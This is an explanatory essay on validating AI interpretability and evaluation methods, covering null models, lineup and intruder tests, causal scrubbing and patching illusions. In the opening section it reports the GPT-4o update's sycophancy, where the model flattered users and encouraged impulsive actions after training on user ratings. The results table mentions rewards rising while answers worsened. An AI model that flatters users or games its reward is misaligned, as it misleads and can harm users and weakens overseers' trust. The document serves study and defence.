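The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this passed review. The company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

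Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations on fixed datasets and an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version. Both looked good. Internal experts also talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable user data, a decision it later described as wrong.

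The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to limit the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it shared a flaw with the training. If people tend to give flattering replies a thumbs-up, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and an A/B test that counts the same ratings shows this as an improvement. A larger test group would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

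The number of replies the experts read probably wasn't the main problem either. If one reply in five had been noticeably sycophantic, a random sample of 20 would have included at least one 99% of the time. The experts noticed something but didn't recognise it as sycophancy.

A single episode can't establish that expert impressions deserve more trust than metrics. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they felt uneasy about most updates, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem.

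OpenAI announced several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process, and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests.
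- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would better measure how well models follow its published principles for their behaviour.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the longer one to a good postmortem of a service outage. OpenAI did not specify in the longer explanation how many testers must object, or how strongly, before it stops a release.

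### The case for looking

In March 2024, Olah and Jermyn's *Reflections on Qualitative Research* defended this kind of evidence in interpretability. They argue that a young field doesn't yet know which measurements to trust and that a single number discards most of the data, though they don't object to measurement itself. Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same means, standard deviations and correlation that look completely different when plotted.

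They are particularly critical of papers that introduce a metric and measure it carefully without showing that it tracks the property of interest, and they include some of their own work in this criticism. In a study of a new penalty for training sparse dictionaries, the summary statistics looked promising, and the researchers did not discover that these were misleading until they inspected the features.

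Olah and Jermyn also point out that a statistical test compares hypotheses somebody has already thought of. A nineteenth-century physicist listing possible sources of the Sun's energy would not have included nuclear reactions. Looking at the data can suggest a new hypothesis, and the GPT-4o testers' unease could have done so too. In that case, though, OpenAI had already discussed sycophancy as a risk and was missing a test for it.

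They propose judging whether a qualitative result is real by looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise and impossible to attribute to the instrument or any other source. For example, no flaw in the lens could have produced the detailed compartments Robert Hooke saw when he looked at cells through a microscope. A result this striking can be good evidence even if it was cherry-picked, because the cells would have been real however many dull specimens Hooke had also examined.

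Ruling out the other sources of structure is the difficult part. Olah and Jermyn warn that it is exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research, and they acknowledge that the structure in a saliency map may come mostly from the photograph. The problem recurred in the crosscoder histogram published later the same year. Its three neat groups were far too regular to be noise, but the loss function had produced much of the pattern. Text is especially risky because a language model's output is well structured whether or not it is true.

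### Looking for faults and certifying their absence

Someone looking for faults can choose the strangest prompts, follow a hunch and stop as soon as something goes wrong. One bad reply proves that bad replies occur, so the prompts don't need to be a random sample. A vague impression is also useful if it leads to a more specific test. After hearing that GPT-4o felt slightly off, OpenAI could have collected prompts in which people described unwise plans and counted how often the old and new versions endorsed them.

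Showing that a fault is absent, or at least rare, takes much more care. The developer has to define a failure in advance, draw prompts at random from the expected use, and read about 3/p replies without finding a failure to show that the failure rate is below p. Planting known failures among the replies would show what share the readers catch. If the developer finds a fault and retrains the model to remove it, the next check needs new prompts, since the model may have improved only on the old ones.

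A bound of one failure in a million requires 3 million clean replies, more than people can practically read. Automated graders can read that many, but they make mistakes, as Eldan and Russinovich found with GPT-4. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose extrapolating from smaller tests. They estimate the probability that each prompt produces a bad reply and study how the highest of these probabilities rises as they test more prompts. They could forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the number of prompts they had tested.

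## What the cases share and which checks catch which faults

In each of the nine cases, people trusted something that a faulty tool or training run could also produce.

| Case | What people saw | What was wrong | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Sharp outlines of the object | Guided Backprop's maps barely changed when the network's weights were random | Randomising the weights |
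| Feature images and top examples | A clear picture or theme for each unit | The displays covered only the strongest responses, and the theme could change with the dataset | Other datasets and newly written texts |
| SAE dashboards | Sensible labels with high scores | SAEs trained on random networks could score about as well | Null models |
| Crosscoder histogram | Three neat groups of latents | The loss function had produced half or more of the chat-only group | Latents that made no sense, then a direct fit to the base model's activations |
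| Truth probe | Low loss and fair accuracy | Every yes-or-no feature can reach the same loss | A short proof and planted distractors |
| Training curves | Rising reward or falling loss | The answers stayed the same or got worse | Human judges, outside tests and random rewards |
| Descriptions of activations | Fluent and often correct answers | The answers could come from the text or from the verbaliser's own knowledge | Text-only baselines and invented facts |
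| Reasoning traces | Readable, plausible reasoning | Graders had access to it during training | In OpenAI's case, a scan of past training runs |
| Sample outputs | Convincing completions, good user ratings | One model still knew much of what it seemed to have forgotten, and another had become sycophantic | Trivia questions, and use after release |

The displays often looked good for reasons unrelated to whether the tool worked. Photographs have sharp edges, ordinary text has themes that still show up when the network is random, and language models write fluently whether or not they are right. The GPT-4o update differed in that its numbers looked good while some testers felt uneasy.

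### Four kinds of fault

Different faults need different checks, so it helps to sort them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) offers a way to do this. Its title refers to the brain-imaging study of a dead salmon, in which the analysis went wrong because it did not correct for the number of comparisons it made. The paper treats every interpretability method as a way of estimating something from limited data, and describes four ways in which this can fail:

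- Estimation error: the result depends on chance, such as the random seed, the sample or the number of things tested.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between measure and claim: researchers measure one thing and draw a conclusion about another.

The paper discusses only some of the nine cases, including saliency maps and SAEs on random networks, so classifying the others requires judgement. Mismatch seems to be the most common fault. An auto-interpretability score tests a label, but people took it as evidence that the network had learned something. Top examples, reward curves, thumbs-up ratings and the Familiarity score in the Harry Potter study have the same problem.

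The truth probe is the clearest case of non-identifiability. The crosscoder had this problem too when it split a shared concept into two latents without increasing the loss. The crosscoder's other fault, complete shrinkage, doesn't fit any of the four types well. The penalty gave a correct dictionary a higher loss than a wrong one. Statisticians call a systematic error like this bias, but the paper's category of estimation error mainly covers random variation and uncorrected comparisons.

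Estimation error explains why truth probes with different random seeds learned different features, and why a small clean sample rules out so little. Misspecification is the hardest type of fault to find in these cases. In the best example, crosscoders left out much of what fine-tuning had changed, even though their labels were accurate.

The accidentally graded reasoning traces fit none of the types because the framework assumes that a researcher is measuring a fixed network, whether well or badly. Grading changes the network and therefore what its reasoning reveals. The paper also excludes exploratory work, which would include the GPT-4o testers' informal conversations.

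### Testing against randomised networks

To test a result against chance, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole method again on B randomised copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

If none of 99 random copies reaches the real score, p = (1 + 0)/(99 + 1) = 1/100. If four of them do, p = 5/100. The 1 added to the top and bottom of the fraction counts the real network. If training made no difference, the real network would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would rank first by chance one time in 100. Twenty random copies are enough for p to fall below the usual limit of 0.05 if none reaches the real score, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

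The paper shows that how good a probe looks depends on what it is compared with. Researchers trained probes on BERT's activations to separate positive from negative film reviews. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing but not significantly better than probes on 100 random copies of BERT. On identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers still contained part-of-speech information, but much of it came from the word vectors.

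A difference with a small p-value is unlikely to be luck, but it may still be trivial. Suppose 99 random networks all score between 0.700 and 0.704 and the trained network scores 0.705. Then p is 0.01, even though training has added almost nothing. The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers lowered it to about 0.38. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones. Yet by the final layers the gap was about 25 times the typical variation among the random versions, because those versions all scored nearly the same. Researchers should report the size of the gap as well as the p-value.

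Many null tests take little compute. A researcher can reset one block of the network, rotate the activations at random or shuffle the labels. Several of these tests take no more than one pass through the network. Tests that require retraining the tool take much more compute. For an SAE that takes 12 hours to train, 99 null versions would take 1,188 hours, or about 50 days on one processor. Nineteen null versions would take nine and a half days and could still give a p-value of 0.05.

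Comparison with a null model also shows only whether a result depends on what the null model removes. A truth probe that has learned to follow Alice's opinion might outperform probes trained on random networks, because a trained network may well represent her opinion better than a random one.

### Scrambled inputs and shuffled answers

Researchers can also scramble a network's inputs without changing the network. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) did this with attention maps, which show how strongly a language model draws on each token when it processes another. People often read these maps as relations between words, such as "Labradoodle" and "dog". The researchers shuffled the token vectors, swapped their positions or added noise to the attention scores, and the maps still looked linguistically structured. They report no measurement of that structure, so this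 finding is itself an informal judgement.

Abdelhalim and colleagues tested a related method, which uses a word's vector to predict the properties people associate with that word. On one collection of 541 concepts, the method scored 0.25 with the real properties, 0.10 with shuffled properties and 0.01 with random values. The shuffled score is 40% of the real one, which makes the raw score misleading on its own but still leaves a clear difference. These figures don't support the researchers' description of the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones.

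Their test of the highest possible score is also useful, because a reader who assumed a maximum of 1 would have thought 0.25 poor. Predicting the properties from the properties themselves scored only 0.27, so 0.25 was close to the maximum for this method. When the researchers replaced only the category of each concept with a random one, the score fell from 0.25 to 0.23. This score therefore can't show whether the model has learned that a Labradoodle is a dog, although the drop may be small partly because all the other properties were still correct.

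### Hiding the real plot among 19 others

A null test needs a score, but the judgement in an informal check is a person's impression of a plot or page. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, proposed testing that impression with a procedure modelled on a police lineup:

1. The analyst generates 19 null plots from data without the structure in question, for example by shuffling one of two variables.
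2. A program inserts the real plot at a random position among them.
3. A viewer who has never seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different.

If the real data have no structure either, the viewer will pick the real plot 1 time in 20, so a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05. The viewer doesn't need to know what to look for, so a lineup can test a discovery that nobody predicted, which an ordinary statistical test can't do.

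Several viewers can strengthen the result. Buja and colleagues use a binomial distribution with a probability of 1/20 to calculate the chance that at least k of K viewers pick the real plot by luck. (Their formula has the inequality the wrong way round.) The chance that at least three of five viewers pick it by luck is about 0.001. But this calculation is optimistic because it treats the picks as independent, when all the viewers see the same real plot. Several may pick it because of an oddity that arose by chance.

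One of Buja and colleagues' own examples shows another weakness. The lineup plotted smoothed curves of wages against work experience for three groups of people. The real difference between the groups was in the middle of the plot, but several null plots had more dramatic differences at the right-hand edge, where there were few data. They suspected that many readers would pick the wrong plot, so they worded the question to direct attention away from the edge. The wording can therefore affect the result, and a failed lineup doesn't prove there is nothing to see.

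A companion procedure, named after the Rorschach inkblot test, measures how easily an analyst sees patterns that aren't there. The analyst looks at a series of null plots, knowing that the real one may be among them, and reports any structure. The share of null plots in which the analyst reports structure estimates how often a broken tool would look good to that person.

The plots are easy to make when null data are easy to generate. R Documentation's *The line-up protocol* describes a function that arranges a lineup of 20 plots by default. The analyst can be the viewer only once, because after that the real plot is familiar. A lineup of crosscoder histograms would take 190 hours, because it needs 19 null crosscoders at ten hours each. SAE pages are much quicker to test, because each SAE has thousands of them and a lineup needs only two SAEs. A researcher could hide one randomly chosen page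 from a trained network among 19 from a randomised one. Bricken and colleagues made a comparison like this in 2023, but they knew which network was which.

### Finding the intruder

An intruder test checks whether a group of examples belongs together. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues invented one for topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. They took the five most probable words in a topic, added a word that was improbable in that topic but common in another, and asked people which word didn't belong. In the group "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". If the topic makes no sense, people guess and are right about one time in six.

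In one topic, the model had grouped "taxis" with "committee", "legislation", "proposal" and "republican", but seven out of eight people picked "taxis" as the intruder.

Researchers had mostly judged topic models by how well they predicted the words in new documents. Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles and found that models that predicted better often had less coherent topics. The kind that usually predicted best did worst when people judged its topics. Choosing a model by its test loss would therefore have tended to favor topics that were harder to understand.

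The test was also cheap. Eight online workers completed each ten-question job, earning 7 to 15 cents each. At those rates, testing 50 topics would have cost $2.80 to $6.

Paulo and Belrose adapted the test to SAEs, using five short texts in place of the words. The test needs no label, so a badly written description can't lower the score of a latent with a clear meaning. They took the test themselves on 56 latents and scored above 80% on a third of them and below 30% on only one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at 0.84 and were generally lower, so it wasn't finding patterns that people couldn't see. A language model can therefore do most of the testing, but the choice of model matters. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.

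*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the same test to Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Of 141 latents, 61 did better than chance at p < 0.05, and about 7 would have done so by luck if none were interpretable. But with 24 trials, a latent needs only nine correct answers, or 38%, to meet this standard, so the researchers counted a latent as interpretable only if it scored at least 50%. They also report that they changed their sample after finding that almost none of the most frequently active latents had a clear meaning, so the results don't describe the dictionary as a whole.

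An intruder test can't detect that a latent fails to activate on texts it should respond to, because the genuine examples all activate it. It also can't show that the network learned anything. A latent in a random network that fires on the word "file" would probably pass easily, particularly since Paulo and Belrose mark the words that activate the latent.

### Replacing everything an explanation calls irrelevant

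People may find a latent's intruder every time even though the network doesn't use that latent. Causal tests address this by changing activations and measuring the effect on the output. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, an explanation of a network implies that some activations don't matter for a given behaviour, and the researcher replaces those activations with ones from an unrelated input. If the explanation is right, the behaviour should remain.

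*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests a well-known explanation of how a small language model continues repeated text. The model has two layers of attention heads, components that move information from one token to another. Suppose a passage mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The tokens are "D", "urs" and "ley", so the model should predict "ley". According to the standard story, it does this in three steps:

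1. A head in the lower layer records at each token which token came before it. At "ley", it records "urs".
2. When the model reaches the second "urs", an induction head in the upper layer looks for a token that followed an earlier "urs", and finds "ley".
3. The induction head copies "ley" to the output.

The researchers had identified both heads by looking at their attention patterns, which seemed to fit the story. On text where such copying helps, the model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received a different text. If L is the loss after replacing only what the story calls irrelevant, the share of the loss recovered is

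(0.213 − L) / (0.213 − 0.160)

The full explanation recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. Its parts recovered more when tested separately: 90% for what the induction head copies, 79% for how earlier tokens are marked, and 51% for what the head searches for. Some of the researchers who first described induction heads had guessed roughly the right numbers in advance.

The researchers then refined the explanation to allow for the average effect of the other lower-layer heads, which raised the share recovered to 62%, and for matches over the last three tokens, which raised it to 76%. Some lower heads also attend to earlier copies of the current token. Leaving these heads untouched gave 91%, and a more precise claim about what they do gave 86%. The 86% version is arguably the better explanation because it is more specific, whereas an explanation that treated everything as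 relevant would recover 100% without explaining anything.

The percentage of loss recovered also depends on the loss that counts as 0% recovered. In a companion experiment on a network that checks whether brackets balance, one explanation recovered 72% of the loss but still left it at 1.22. Since 26% of the examples were balanced, giving every example a 26% probability of being balanced would have achieved a loss of about 0.57. The network was usually very confident, so its mistakes added a lot of loss, and the percentage was measured from an extremely high baseline. Errors can also cancel out in an average, which is a reason to examine the loss on individual examples too.

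### Backup pathways and the patching illusion

Causal tests can miss a component that matters. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that when researchers disable an attention head, later parts of the network often make up for some of the loss. This repair is noisy, but it occurs across the whole range of text the models were trained on. A small drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that the disabled head was unimportant.

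Redundancy can also make two incompatible explanations look equally good. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off B doesn't change the output, which fits the explanation that only A matters. Switching off A doesn't change it either, which fits the explanation that only B matters. To distinguish between them, a researcher can set A to 1 when the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which contradicts the claim that only B matters. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

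The opposite error is to find a cause where there is none. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen with subspace patching, in which a researcher copies only one direction of an activation from one input to another. The method can produce the expected change by switching on a pathway that the network wasn't using. A small network shows how. For an input x of 1 or −1, let its activation be

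h = (x, 0, x)

and its output be 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The network never reads h₁, and h₂ is always zero, so h₃ alone carries the information. Suppose a researcher suspects the direction (1, 1, 0) and patches it from the input −1 into the input 1. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (0, −1, 1), and the output changes from 1 to

2 × (−1) + 1 = −1

This is what the network would output for −1, so the result could be mistaken for evidence that the direction carries the input. The patch used the difference in h₁, which doesn't affect the output, to push h₂ to a value it never has in normal use. Patching h₁ and h₂ separately would reveal the problem, because neither patch changes the output.

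A causal result may also fail to hold on other inputs. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes an SAE latent for refusal that researchers found using chat-format text, but that did not generalise to ordinary web text in the same model. An auditor who relied on that latent would need to test it on every format the model will handle.

### Does the tool beat a simpler method?

A company that wants to detect dangerous requests can test whether an SAE detects them better than a simpler method, and may not need to settle what a latent means. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes did better than probes built on SAE latents at detecting harmful intent in prompts, and gave SAE research a lower priority.

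*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compares SAE-based probes with ordinary ones. For each dataset, the researchers found the single latent that best separated the two classes and had GPT-4o label it. Some labels fitted the task. For instance, the best latent for deciding whether a historical figure was male responded to references to women. Other labels were wrong, and some latents had no apparent connection with the subject. Such latents might reveal flaws in a dataset, but the researchers note that ordinary classifiers may be able to do this too. They see two advantages in SAEs. Ready-made labels are available on sites such as Neuronpedia, and SAEs can separate many features, while an ordinary probe finds only one broad direction.

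High interpretability scores are only a rough guide to usefulness. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's auto-interpretability score with how well it steered the model. They steered by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations while it answered a request. A language model rated whether the answer expressed the latent's concept, followed the request and read fluently, and they combined these ratings into a score from 0 to 2.

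They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of SAEs:

τ = share of pairs ranked the same way − share ranked the opposite way

The rank correlation (τ) between the SAEs' interpretability and their steering performance was 0.298. Assuming no ties, the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (τ = 0.54) and disappeared for those with several hundred active latents.

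Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This roughly doubled the steering scores, though they were still below 0.4 out of 2. An SAE's interpretability score had almost no relation to how much its steering score improved (τ = −0.069). The researchers conclude that interpretability and usefulness diverge even further among the best latents. But they measured percentage improvement, and an SAE that starts with a low score has more room to improve, so the result doesn't show that interpretability is unrelated to the final steering score.

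AxBench, the benchmark that supplied the steering score, found that even simple baselines outperform SAEs at steering. An SAE that steers better than other SAEs may therefore still be the wrong choice for steering a model.

Tests of usefulness can mislead too. A probe can detect only a property that someone has thought of, but an auditor may want an SAE to find unexpected ones. A fair test of that use would give auditors a model with a hidden fault and compare their success with and without the tool, as Anthropic did with its NLAs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that practical benchmarks also need null models, because a useless tool may score well on them.

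### From minutes to weeks

Running the quickest checks first makes sense, since a failure may make the rest unnecessary. The times below are rough estimates for a small team that already has the model and the tool.

| Check | Time | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the starting loss with its predicted value | Minutes | Bugs in the training code | Anything the loss doesn't measure |
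| Work out whether a wrong answer could have the same loss | An hour | Non-identifiability, as in the truth probe | Which answer training will actually find |
| Scramble the weights, inputs or labels and rerun a finished tool | Minutes to hours | Displays that hardly depend on the network | Tools that track the wrong property |
| Read exactly what the grader or tool receives | Hours | Text that should have been hidden | Faults in a tiny share of cases |
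| Give a simpler method the same task | Hours | Tools that add nothing | Uses for which no simple method exists |
| Run a lineup or an intruder test | Hours to a day | Patterns that aren't distinctive or coherent | Latents that are silent when they should fire |
| Plant a known answer | Days | Blind spots and borrowed answers | Faults unlike the planted one |
| Retrain the tool on null models | Days to weeks | High scores that need little learning | Faults that the null models don't imitate |
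| Test a mechanism by causal scrubbing | Days to weeks | Plausible but incomplete explanations | Backup pathways and errors that cancel |
| Compare people's success with and without the tool | Weeks | Tools that don't help in practice | Problems unlike those in the trial |

Checks that take little work would have caught several of the nine faults, including those in Guided Backprop and the truth probe. Finding the crosscoder's fault took more work, because Minder and colleagues had to develop a new measurement. They thought of it partly because so many of the latents made no sense when people read them, so browsing the pages was a useful start even though it couldn't settle the question.

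The order of the checks should depend on the intended use. A researcher who wants ideas for the next experiment can stop after the quick checks, because the experiment will test the idea. A company that plans to release a model because a tool found no deception first needs to test the tool on a planted example of deception, even if this takes several days. Anyone who relies on reasoning traces should begin by checking what the graders receive and repeat that check for every new training task, since a single faulty task can affect the model even if the team checked the others carefully.
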